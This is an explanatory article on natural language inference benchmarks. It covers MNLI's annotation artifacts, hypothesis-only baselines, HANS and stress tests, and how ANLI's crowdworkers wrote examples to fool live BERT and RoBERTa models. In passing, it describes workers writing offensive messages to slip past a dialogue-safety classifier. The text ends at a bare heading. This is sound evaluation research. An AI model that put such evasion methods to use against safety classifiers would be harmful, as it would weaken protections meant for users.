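# Adversarially collected natural language inference datasets: ANLI and MNLI as measures of reasoning

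## What does MNLI ask of a model, and why were high scores on it doubted?

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives a premise, which is a text it takes as given, and a hypothesis, which is a sentence it judges against the premise. It labels the hypothesis "entailment" if it is definitely correct given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely incorrect, and "neutral" if it is neither. Researchers have compared language-processing systems on this task since the mid-2000s, at first under the name "recognising textual entailment".

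The debate over what success at natural language inference proves centres on two English datasets. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced the first, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced the second, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), in *Adversarial NLI*. They paid people to write examples that a current model would get wrong, because evidence had accumulated that models could score well on MNLI and similar datasets without understanding much.

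Three pairs from MNLI illustrate its labels. "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" entails that the controller got a third transmission from American 11. "Met my first girlfriend that way" contradicts "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" are a neutral pair, because someone who says the first may or may not also say the second.

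"Definitely" has its everyday sense here, which is looser than a logician's. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) illustrates the difference with two examples. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever "tall" and "thin" mean, so the entailment is formal. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean, so the entailment is semantic. Most NLI entailments are semantic, and a few depend on implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating.

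NLI is used as a test of understanding partly because it is convenient. A translation system has to understand a sentence and then also produce a good one in another language, so its failures are hard to interpret. An NLI system only has to pick a label. Williams and colleagues argue that the remaining difficulty is in handling meaning, including quantifiers, tense, belief, what a pronoun refers to, and which of two readings an ambiguous sentence has. Others made larger claims. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, quote Yoav Goldberg's view that solving NLI perfectly "entails human level understanding of language". They also quote the claim in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) that a good system needs to handle "nearly the full complexity of natural language understanding".

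That argument depends heavily on the word "perfectly." Perfect performance on every possible pair would be impressive, but a high score on one sample of pairs supports a much weaker conclusion, because the sample may leave out the difficult cases or offer an easier way to the right label.

### How people wrote the pairs

MNLI's method comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They recruited about 2,500 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and showed them captions of photographs without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested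 "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Each caption therefore yielded one hypothesis per label, and the full corpus contains 570,152 pairs.

Captions also helped with a problem of reference. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same sinking. Workers who imagine a single photo tend to assume this without being told to.

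To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues sent about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each. This gave each checked pair five labels, including the writer's own. Any label with at least three votes became the gold label, the one treated as correct. About 2% of the checked pairs had no such majority.

Williams and colleagues kept the procedure but replaced the captions with sentences from ten genres of American English. The training set has 392,702 pairs from five of them: fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine, telephone conversations and travel guides. The development and test sets have 20,000 pairs each, 2,000 per genre. Half of each set is "matched", with premises from the five training genres. The "mismatched" half uses the other five: the 9/11 Commission report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and the language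 magazine *Verbatim*. Comparing the two halves shows whether a model scores lower on genres absent from its training data. Four additional workers labelled each development and test pair, while training pairs have only the writer's label.

MNLI was at first harder for models than SNLI. ESIM, a neural network close to the best on SNLI in 2017, scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores about 36%. Scores climbed quickly after *GLUE* (2018), a suite of language-understanding tasks, included MNLI. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a large version of BERT, a network trained on a large amount of raw text before it is trained on a specific task, reached almost 87%. Its successor RoBERTa reached about 91%. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, had estimated human accuracy on MNLI at 92%.

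Around 2019, it was natural to read high MNLI scores as a sign that machines had nearly caught up with people at inference. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) later found that papers announcing new large language models had almost entirely stopped reporting NLI scores.

### What the writers left behind

Asking one person for a true, a possible and a false sentence about the same line, over and over, for pay, invites habits. The quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something. For a true one you can drop a detail, and for a possible one you can add a reason. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found traces of all three habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They measured how closely a word goes with a label by pointwise mutual information:

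PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when the word tells you nothing about the label, and it grows as the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" went with contradiction, "because" with neutral, and vague words such as "some" and "various" with entailment. Such a word is a cue, which many papers call an "annotation artifact". A cue is a surface feature that predicts the label without the need for inference. Williams and colleagues had already noticed that 48% of MNLI development pairs containing negation were contradictions, rather than the expected third.

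Some of the habits seem to come from the instructions. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI, and both ideas appear in the worked example about the dogs. The example also includes a purpose clause, "to catch a stick", and such clauses are a sign of neutral sentences. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the writers, which is plausible, but they had no second dataset collected with a different example to compare.

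Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. In SNLI, they found "Nobody" in 52 hypotheses, all contradictions. "Sleeping" occurs in 108, 88% of them contradictions, presumably because a sleeping person can't be doing what the caption describes.

The five words most typical of contradiction in MNLI each occur in fewer than 8% of the contradicting hypotheses, so no single word matters much. To measure how well a model could do using all the cues together, both groups trained a hypothesis-only baseline. They deleted every premise, trained an ordinary classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, and tested it on new hypotheses, again without premises. The classifier did far better than always choosing the most common label. On a dataset free of cues it should do no better than that, because a hypothesis such as "The man is sleeping"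 has no correct label without its premise.

| Accuracy without premises (%) | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Gururangan and colleagues, counts of words and word pairs | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Poliak and colleagues, neural network (MNLI development sets) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. There was no gain on three of the five datasets where people judged existing pairs. However, one dataset generated by rule gave a gain of 21 points, so hypotheses written by people are not the only source of the problem. Some of that gain came from world knowledge, which is a less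 troubling shortcut. For example, without reading the premise, a model can guess that experts were sentient and that a campaign was not.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested three models that see both the premise and the hypothesis. They split the test sets into an Easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a Hard part, which it got wrong. The best of the three models, DIIN, scored 77.0% on the matched MNLI test set, with 87.6% on the Easy part and 64.1% on the Hard part. They concluded that such models "rely heavily" on cues. The gap is large, but 64.1% is still well above chance on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so DIIN was using some information from the premise.

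Later work pursued this objection. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger took pairs that a hypothesis-only model got right and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. Full models often switched to the new label, even though the cue in the hypothesis still favored the old one. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that full models sometimes rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

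A low hypothesis-only score can also mislead. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng and colleagues put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination revealed the label. A model given both sentences could score 100% without any inference, while a model given either sentence alone scored at chance. The hypothesis-only baseline, which *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses, can therefore prove that the hypotheses contain a cue, but not that a full model uses it or that a dataset has no cues.

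Removing the easy pairs afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if you delete every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a new cue for those labels. They suggested changing how the examples are written, perhaps with a model that flags overused patterns as people write.

### Tests where the cue points the wrong way

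*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers usually test whether a model uses a cue by writing new examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for a cue that no hypothesis-only baseline could detect, because it lies in the relation between the two sentences. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the words still match, but the premise no longer entails the hypothesis.

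MNLI's training data does little to separate these strategies. McCoy and colleagues looked at training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and counted 2,158 labeled as entailment and 261 with another label. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise only (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"), so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not" and still predict entailment from word overlap in other cases.

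Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. It has 30 templates, each used to generate 1,000 pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the rest. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment", so chance accuracy is 50%. The model in the table is a smaller BERT trained on MNLI. It scored 84% on the MNLI test set.

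| Shortcut | Pair on which it fails | BERT when the shortcut is right | BERT when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the hypothesis's words are in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

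Guessing would have got half of the last column right. BERT scored far below that, as it would if it systematically used the shortcut. Three older models scored no higher than 11% in any of the same cells.

Some sentences in HANS are strange. Few people would write "The lawyer by the actor ran", and crowdworkers scored only 76% on the dataset, though linguists scored 97%. But the crowdworkers were right on 75% of entailments and 77% of the rest, so they did not lean towards "entailment" as the models did.

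BERT may have been incapable of these distinctions, or MNLI may have lacked examples of them. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such tests, describes how to separate the two explanations by training the model on some of the test's own material and seeing whether the failure disappears. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, while its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. This seems the most damaging result for MNLI as a measure, because two versions of one model with nearly the same MNLI score had opposite results on a test of who did what to whom.

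However, the added pairs helped only in some cases. When they included passive sentences that don't entail their hypothesis but none that do, BERT got every example of the missing kind wrong, probably because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) had published a broader set of tests a year earlier, in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They sorted the mistakes of a leading MNLI model by apparent cause and wrote programs to generate more pairs of each kind. One program replaced a word with its antonym, pairing "I love the Cinderella story" with "I hate the Cinderella story". Six models that scored between 63% and 75% on the MNLI development sets scored between 4% and 36% on these pairs, mostly because they answered "entailment" when the two sentences shared nearly all their words. The automatic labels had some noise (in a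 sample, at least two of three human checkers agreed on contradiction for 86% of pairs), but far too little to explain the drop. On pairs that need simple arithmetic comparison, such as whether someone with 350 pounds of cement has less than 750, no model reached the 33% expected from random guessing.

Another stress test added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, which changes no label. Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average. The extra errors were false neutrals, so the drop was not caused by models treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. Naik and colleagues concluded that the added words lowered accuracy mainly by reducing the proportion of words the two sentences shared. Training on the phrase brought one model back to 69%, but that model scored 49% when the phrase was replaced with "green is not red".

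Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, still concludes from such work that models do NLI by matching patterns, with little deeper reasoning. The NLI experiments he cites test no models newer than BERT's generation and early open models such as Llama-2, so they are weak evidence about 2026 systems.

### Three things "reasoning quality" can mean

Critics of MNLI made different complaints. "Reasoning quality" can mean answering hard items correctly, answering correctly when cues are absent or misleading, or reaching the answer through sound steps.

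Items that are hard for a model may be easy for people or for other models. The Hard part of MNLI is hard for a classifier that counts words in hypotheses. Every model in the stress tests did badly on the arithmetic pairs, yet human checkers rated 98% of a sample as trivial. A low score on hard items is therefore not enough to show that they require deep inference.

HANS tests whether a model still gives the right label when word overlap is misleading. The items can be very simple, and nobody who reads English has trouble with the one about the doctor and the actor. A good result rules out only the shortcuts that the designers thought of.

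A label doesn't show how a model reached it. BERT's "entailment" label in the example of the judge and the actor is correct whether BERT relied on grammar or word overlap, and its 100% on HANS after extra training could reflect a grasp of grammar or memorization of thirty templates. Assessing how a model reached its answer requires other evidence, such as the proof steps that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* examines.

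ANLI is the most direct attempt to collect hard items, since its writers looked for pairs that a particular model got wrong. A model can get a pair wrong because a cue misled it, it lacked some knowledge, or the pair was unclear, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

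## How do people write examples that defeat a model?

ANLI's writers were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Like MNLI's writers, they read a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit a label. In ANLI, however, a model called the target model labelled each hypothesis as soon as the writer submitted it, and the writer had to keep writing until the model got one wrong or the tries ran out. Nie and colleagues compare the writer to a "white hat" hacker, who attacks a system to find its weak points.

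Some of the habits that left cues in MNLI no longer work when writers have to fool a model. ANLI's first target model had been trained on MNLI, so if a writer made a true sentence false by adding "never", the model would probably have labelled it correctly, and the writer would have had to try something else.

### One pair from start to finish

The writer starts with a premise, which Nie and colleagues call the context, and one target label instead of MNLI's three. In one pair from the first round, the premise was a short Wikipedia passage about Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican journalist and editorial director of the newspaper *El Mañana*. The passage names some media outlets he had worked for and mentions his assassination. The target label was entailment, so the writer needed a sentence that was definitely correct given the passage but that the model would mislabel.

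The writer submitted "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The interface then showed the probability the target model gave each of the three labels. The model wrongly predicted "neutral", so the writer was finished. If it had correctly predicted "entailment", the writer could have tried again with the same premise and label, up to five tries in R1 and ten in the later rounds.

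A writer learns more from the model's probabilities than from "right" or "wrong" alone. Suppose "Somebody killed Mora García" gets 95% for entailment and a version with a rarer verb gets 60%. The model is right both times, but the writer now knows to try more changes like that one.

In the prompt, which they published with the data, Nie and colleagues asked writers who had fooled the model for "a reason for your statement belonging to the category" and for why they thought it was difficult for the system. This writer replied that an assassination requires another person, and that the system had most likely not recognised the phrase "laid waste". The second explanation is a guess, because the writer saw only the model's three probabilities, not how it arrived at them. People usually lay waste to a city or a country, so the model may have had trouble with this odd use of the phrase rather than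 the phrase itself.

Some writers didn't answer both halves of the prompt. An R3 premise describes a motorcyclist who collided with a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary". The writer's whole explanation was that lampposts don't typically move, which justifies the label but doesn't address the model's mistake. Still, dataset creators rarely ask writers about the model's mistake. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (2020) used ANLI to study such explanations because those in comparable datasets only cover why the gold label is correct. Every development and test pair in ANLI has an explanation, as do some of the training pairs.

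Finally, two other workers, the verifiers, labelled the pair about Mora García. Both chose entailment, and the pair went into the R1 development set.

When the first two verifiers disagree, a third breaks the tie. This happened with an R2 pair whose premise defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons. The hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The writer's target label was contradiction, but the model predicted entailment. The first verifier chose contradiction, the second neutral and the third contradiction, so the pair counted as a verified error. The second verifier probably chose neutral because a weapon made for close combat might also be good to throw.

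### What the writers were paid for

A writer who is paid to make a model fail can earn the money, on purpose or by accident, by writing a sentence that doesn't fit the target label. If the target is contradiction but the hypothesis is really neutral, a model that answers "neutral" is right, and the interface still counts the answer as an error. Nie and colleagues therefore paid bonuses only for errors that other people had confirmed. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used the same rule in 20 rounds of collection on a small set of premises.

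Nie and colleagues also raised the pay as the rounds became harder, though they don't give dollar amounts. In *Dynabench*, which shares several authors with ANLI, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) estimate that an ANLI example cost about $1.00 to create and validate. MNLI's and SNLI's creators gave them figures of $0.64 for a validated MNLI example and about $0.50 for SNLI. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid workers $2.00 to write up to five reading-comprehension questions against a live model, which took 9 to 12 minutes on average.

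Adversarial examples cost more than standard ones because many attempts fail and the successful ones need checking. Kiela and colleagues expect the price to rise further as models become harder to beat, but argue that the extra money "could turn out to be a bargain" if a harder dataset lasts longer as a benchmark. Nie and colleagues add that verification is probably worth paying for in standard collection too, which seems right given that each of MNLI's training labels comes from only one person.

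### Different rules for training and test data

Hypotheses that failed to fool the model were kept. Each hypothesis was sorted by the model's answer and, if the model was wrong, by the verifiers' judgments.

| Target model's answer | Verifiers | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Nobody checked the label | Training set only |
| Wrong | The first two agreed with the writer | Training, development or test set |
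| Wrong | One of the first two agreed with the writer, and so did a third | Training, development or test set |
| Wrong | Two agreed with each other and overruled the writer | Training set only |
| Wrong | No agreement | Discarded |

The development and test sets therefore contain only pairs that a target model got wrong and that at least two verifiers labelled as the writer intended. The training set consists mostly of pairs that the target models got right. Over the three rounds, the models answered about 81% of the hypotheses correctly, and those hypotheses could only go into the training set, with no label except the writer's. A rough calculation from the published error rates suggests that they make up at least four in five training pairs, and that fewer than one in ten training pairs are verified model errors.

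This asymmetry affects nearly every comparison that involves ANLI. The same process produced MNLI's training set and its matched test set, so a model trained on MNLI is tested on the kind of pairs it was trained on. A model trained on ANLI is trained mainly on pairs of a kind that the ANLI test sets exclude. If it scores badly, this mismatch may be part of the reason, along with the difficulty of the inferences. The selection of test pairs also guarantees that R1's target model scores zero on the R1 test set.

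The label proportions differ as well. The development and test sets have almost exactly a third of each label, while the training set is 42% neutral, 32% entailment and 26% contradiction. A model that learns from the training data to favour "neutral" gets no benefit from that preference on the test set.

Bartolo and colleagues used a stricter rule: for both training and testing, they kept only the questions their model got wrong. ANLI would have roughly 16,000 pairs under that rule instead of almost 170,000. Nie and colleagues argue that hypotheses can be useful for training even if they failed to defeat the model and nobody verified them, because the contest gave the writers a reason to work carefully. They also acknowledge that the unchecked training labels could be improved.

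### Three rounds of targets

After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new training pairs to their existing data and trained new models on all of it, which writers then tried to fool in the next round. Nie and colleagues call this procedure HAMLET, for "Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training".

| Round | Target | Target's training data | Sources of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | One BERT-Large model | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia |
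| R2 | Several RoBERTa-Large models | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, R1 | Wikipedia (new passages) |
| R3 | Several RoBERTa-Large models | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, R1, R2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, formal speech, how-to articles, passages from an older entailment dataset |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset. The version used here pairs each claim with evidence for or against it, so a model can treat the evidence as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis. The Wikipedia premises in R1 and R2 are passages of 250 to 600 characters from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, or from searching with HotpotQA's questions. In R3, the news comes from a large archive of web pages, the fiction from short stories and children's books, the formal speech from transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates, and the how-to articles from WikiHow.

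These premises are long by MNLI's standards. In the samples that Nie and colleagues compared, every R1 and R2 premise had more than twenty words, as did 98% of R3 premises, compared with under 40% of MNLI premises. Nie and colleagues chose longer passages because they expected them to lead to harder examples. That's sensible for a difficult benchmark, but it means that ANLI differs from MNLI in at least two ways: the length of the premises and the presence of a target model. If a model does worse on ANLI than on MNLI, you can't tell from the scores alone how much of the difference comes from the adversarial writing.

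R2 and R3 used several target models. Nie and colleagues looked for the training settings that gave RoBERTa its best score on the R1 development set, then trained several copies with those settings and different random seeds. A seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the order in which the model receives its examples, so copies with different seeds make somewhat different mistakes. Each time a writer submitted a hypothesis, the interface picked one copy at random to label it. The paper calls this an "ensemble", a word that more often refers to several models whose answers are pooled.

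The purpose was to stop writers from exploiting the peculiarities of one network. With ten tries against the same model, a patient writer could find a phrase that makes it fail for no good reason and then use the phrase in every job. If a different copy may label the next try, a trick works reliably only when the copies share the weakness. However, copies with the same architecture and training data will share many weaknesses, including some that another architecture wouldn't have. Kiela and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in a fourth round of collection by using two target models with different architectures. They also asked writers to explain separately why the label was right and why the model might be wrong.

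Retraining between rounds should also change what people write. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, describe how this would work for numbers. If the R1 model handles numbers badly, writers will notice, and the R1 development set will contain many pairs about dates and ages. A model trained on R1 ought to be better with numbers, so writers who use them in R2 will fool it less often, and fewer such pairs will reach the R2 development set. Each development set would then partly reflect what its target models were bad at. This assumes that a new model retains what it learned from earlier rounds. The explanation is also less informative about R3, because the premises changed along with the models, and people write different things about a court transcript than about an encyclopedia entry.

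Meta AI (2020) wrote in its announcement of the dataset that repeating this process makes the task "impossible to saturate", meaning that models could never permanently reach the top score. This could be true only of the procedure, because the three published test sets don't change. Nie and colleagues wrote more cautiously in their paper that if models caught up quickly, it would always be possible to collect another round.

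### How often the writers won

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 | 10,776 |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 162,865 |
| Development pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Model errors before verification | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| Model errors after verification | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
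| Tries per verified error, mean / median | 3.4 / 2 | 6.4 / 4 | 6.4 / 4 | 5.7 / 3 |
| Seconds per verified error, mean / median | 199 / 125 | 355 / 189 | 284 / 157 | 283 / 156 |

The error rates are shares of all the examples in a round. Before verification, an error is any example where the model's answer differed from the writer's target label. After verification, only those that at least two other people confirmed still count.

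Verifiers confirmed about 62% of the apparent model errors in R1, but only about half in R2 and R3. One likely reason for the drop is that a better model is wrong less often, so when it disagrees with a writer, the writer is more often wrong. Without verification, many examples in the later test sets would have penalised models for correct answers. Verifiers also make mistakes, so the check reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

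Nie and colleagues treat the falling error rate as a sign that the models were improving, assuming that the writers stayed equally good and the premises equally hard. The verified error rate fell by more than half between R1 and R2, but the drop can't be credited to the adversarial training data in particular, because other things changed too. RoBERTa replaced BERT, FEVER joined the training data along with the R1 pairs, and the limit on tries rose from five to ten. The higher limit could lower the error rate even with an identical model, because a writer who failed five times had to stop in R1 but could make five more attempts in R2 at a premise and label that had already proved difficult.

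A cleaner comparison is between R2 and the part of R3 that also used Wikipedia. In both, writers had up to ten tries to fool RoBERTa models, and the main known difference was that the R3 models had trained on the R2 pairs. The verified error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, and the mean number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4. The median time per verified error barely changed, from 189 seconds to 190. Nie and colleagues say that the error rate on Wikipedia premises decreased "substantially", which seems too strong for a drop of about one percentage point, although they did predict a drop. On R3 as a whole, the rate was slightly higher than in R2, probably because the other genres were less familiar to the models.

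They also point out that although the R3 target models had trained on nearly everything available, people with no special expertise still typically needed only four tries and under three minutes to find a verified mistake.

### Writers who appear only in the test sets

Some workers, whom Nie and colleagues call "exclusive" annotators, wrote pairs only for the test sets. This was a response to a 2019 finding by Mor Geva, Yoav Goldberg and Jonathan Berant that models can learn the habits of a dataset's writers instead of the task. If the same worker writes training and test pairs and always makes neutral sentences in the same way, a model can learn that habit and use it to answer test questions correctly. It can't do this with exclusive annotators because their writing isn't in the training data.

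The exclusive pairs are a subset of each test set. Three models trained on all of ANLI together with SNLI, MNLI and FEVER scored lower on these pairs than on the full test set. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on the exclusive pairs and 53.7% on the full set. XLNet, another pretrained network, scored 52.0% and 55.1%, and BERT scored 44.2% and 49.3%.

Nie and colleagues call these differences negligible and conclude that the models don't rely too much on writing style. Their other results suggest that this conclusion is a bit too strong. When BERT and RoBERTa were trained only on SNLI and MNLI, their scores on the exclusive pairs were within half a point of their scores on the full test set. So the exclusive pairs don't seem to be harder, and the gap appears only once a model has trained on the other writers' work. The full test set also includes the exclusive pairs, which makes the gap look smaller than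 it would if the two groups of writers were compared directly. A few points of the ANLI scores may therefore come from familiarity with particular writers. That effect is small compared with the effect of the cues in SNLI and MNLI, and measuring it required the exclusive writers.

### Earlier contests between people and models

The "build it, break it" format comes from computer security, where one team writes a program and another looks for flaws in it. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) adapted it for language. Teams of "builders" made systems for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Teams of "breakers" saw the systems' answers on some sample sentences and then wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, hoping a system would get one right and the other wrong. For example, a crude system might correctly label "I love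 this movie!" as positive but label "I'm mad for this movie!" as negative because of the word "mad".

The breakers had no live model to test their ideas on, and nobody retrained the systems afterwards. But their method was better than ANLI's at locating the cause of an error. If a system fails after you change one phrase, that phrase probably caused the error. ANLI doesn't match each pair with a near-identical one that the model got right, so the only direct evidence of the cause is the writer's guess.

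*Trick Me If You Can* (2018), one of the projects that introduced live feedback, showed question writers a system's predictions, and some interpretation of them, while they edited. *Mastering the Dungeon* (2017) introduced a multi-round game in which workers earned a bonus if their examples trained a better model than a rival's did.

The closest forerunner is *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with ANLI. Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe, retrained the classifier on the results, and repeated this for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. Workers had two tries for each point, and the points had no cash value. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. ANLI has no such rule, so an earlier target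 model might have labelled an R3 pair correctly. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that models may forget what they learned earlier as they train on new data, and recommend testing on every round, not only the most recent.

Unlike Nie and colleagues, Dinan and colleagues also collected another 3,000 offensive messages with the same instructions but no model to beat. About 18% of those contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of the first adversarial round and 1.2% of the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the non-adversarial messages and 9.8% of the third adversarial round. In samples of 100 messages of each kind, human readers found more figurative language in the adversarial ones (19% against 11%) and more that depended on knowledge of the world (14% against 8%). Because the two tasks differed only in whether there was a model to beat, this is good evidence that trying to beat a model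 changes what people write. Nie and colleagues can compare ANLI's pairs only with datasets whose premises were also different.

All of these projects differ from adversarial filtering, in which a model selects from existing examples. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) repeatedly removed the SNLI pairs whose labels were easiest for simple classifiers to predict, which reduced model accuracy from 92% to 62%.

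## Is ANLI hard in general, or hard for the models it was written against?

ANLI's test sets contain only pairs that a target model got wrong, so a target model can be expected to score low. Low scores from other models would be better evidence that ANLI is hard in general. Nie and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on various mixtures of data and tested them on each round. Their 2019 results describe only that generation of models.

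| Model and training data | R1 | R2 | R3 | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI (R1's target) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT: the same plus R1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT: the same plus R1 and R2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, R1 (R2's target) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa: the same plus R2 (R3's target) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
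| BERT: everything | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet: everything | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa: everything | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

With all the training data available, RoBERTa scored 91% on MNLI but only 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds of ANLI.

The models targeted in R2 and R3 scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, well below the 33.3% expected from guessing. They scored above zero only because a pair that fooled one copy of the model might not fool another. Nie and colleagues infer that the writers found weaknesses of this kind of model in general, not of a single copy. That seems right, but the evidence is limited because the copies differed only in their random seeds.

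BERT is a better comparison. After training on R1, it scored 32.6% on R2, 13 points above RoBERTa's 19.3%. After training on R1 and R2, it scored 33.4% on R3, also 13 points above RoBERTa. Yet BERT is clearly weaker on MNLI, and its training data was the same as RoBERTa's apart from FEVER. BERT did no better than guessing, so there is little reason to think it understood these pairs better than RoBERTa did. RoBERTa did worse than guessing because the writers had selected pairs that it got wrong.

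### A toy case

Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 items right. Each makes 100 errors, and 40 of these are the same. Someone then builds a test from A's 100 errors. A scores 0% on it and B scores 60%, although they are equally good. The general rule is:

score of B on A's errors = 1 − (errors that A and B share) / (errors that A makes)

B's total number of errors doesn't appear in the formula. Two more models show why this matters.

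| Model | Errors in 1,000 items | Errors shared with A | Score on all items | Score on A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 100 | 40 | 90% | 60% |
| C | 200 | 40 | 80% | 60% |
| D | 50 | 50 | 95% | 50% |

C makes twice as many errors as B overall, but the two tie on the examples that A gets wrong. D is the best of the four overall, but it scores lower than B and C on those examples because A also makes all of D's remaining errors.

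The formula also gives a baseline for real results. If A's and B's errors were unrelated, B would get about 10 of A's 100 errors wrong and score its usual 90%. The further an untargeted model's accuracy on the target's errors falls below its usual level, the more of those errors it shares.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that this kind of selection makes absolute scores on adversarially collected test sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Any model that makes errors will score zero on a test built only from those errors. Even a perfect annotator could score 0% on a test built this way, because people sometimes disagree about a label for good reasons, and the test could consist only of cases where the annotator was outvoted.

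Bowman, who helped create both SNLI and MNLI, also found several papers that cite ANLI without mentioning how its pairs were collected. One used it to claim that language models ignore negation, and another to claim that examples involving numerical reasoning are hard for models. ANLI's scores can't support the first claim, because a model could handle negation correctly in thousands of sentences and none of them would reach the test set.

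An untargeted model's score still carries some information. In the toy case, B's 60% means that B shares 40% of A's errors. Whether you can infer anything about B's ability from this depends on how the errors of real models overlap.

### What happened when eighteen models chose the test

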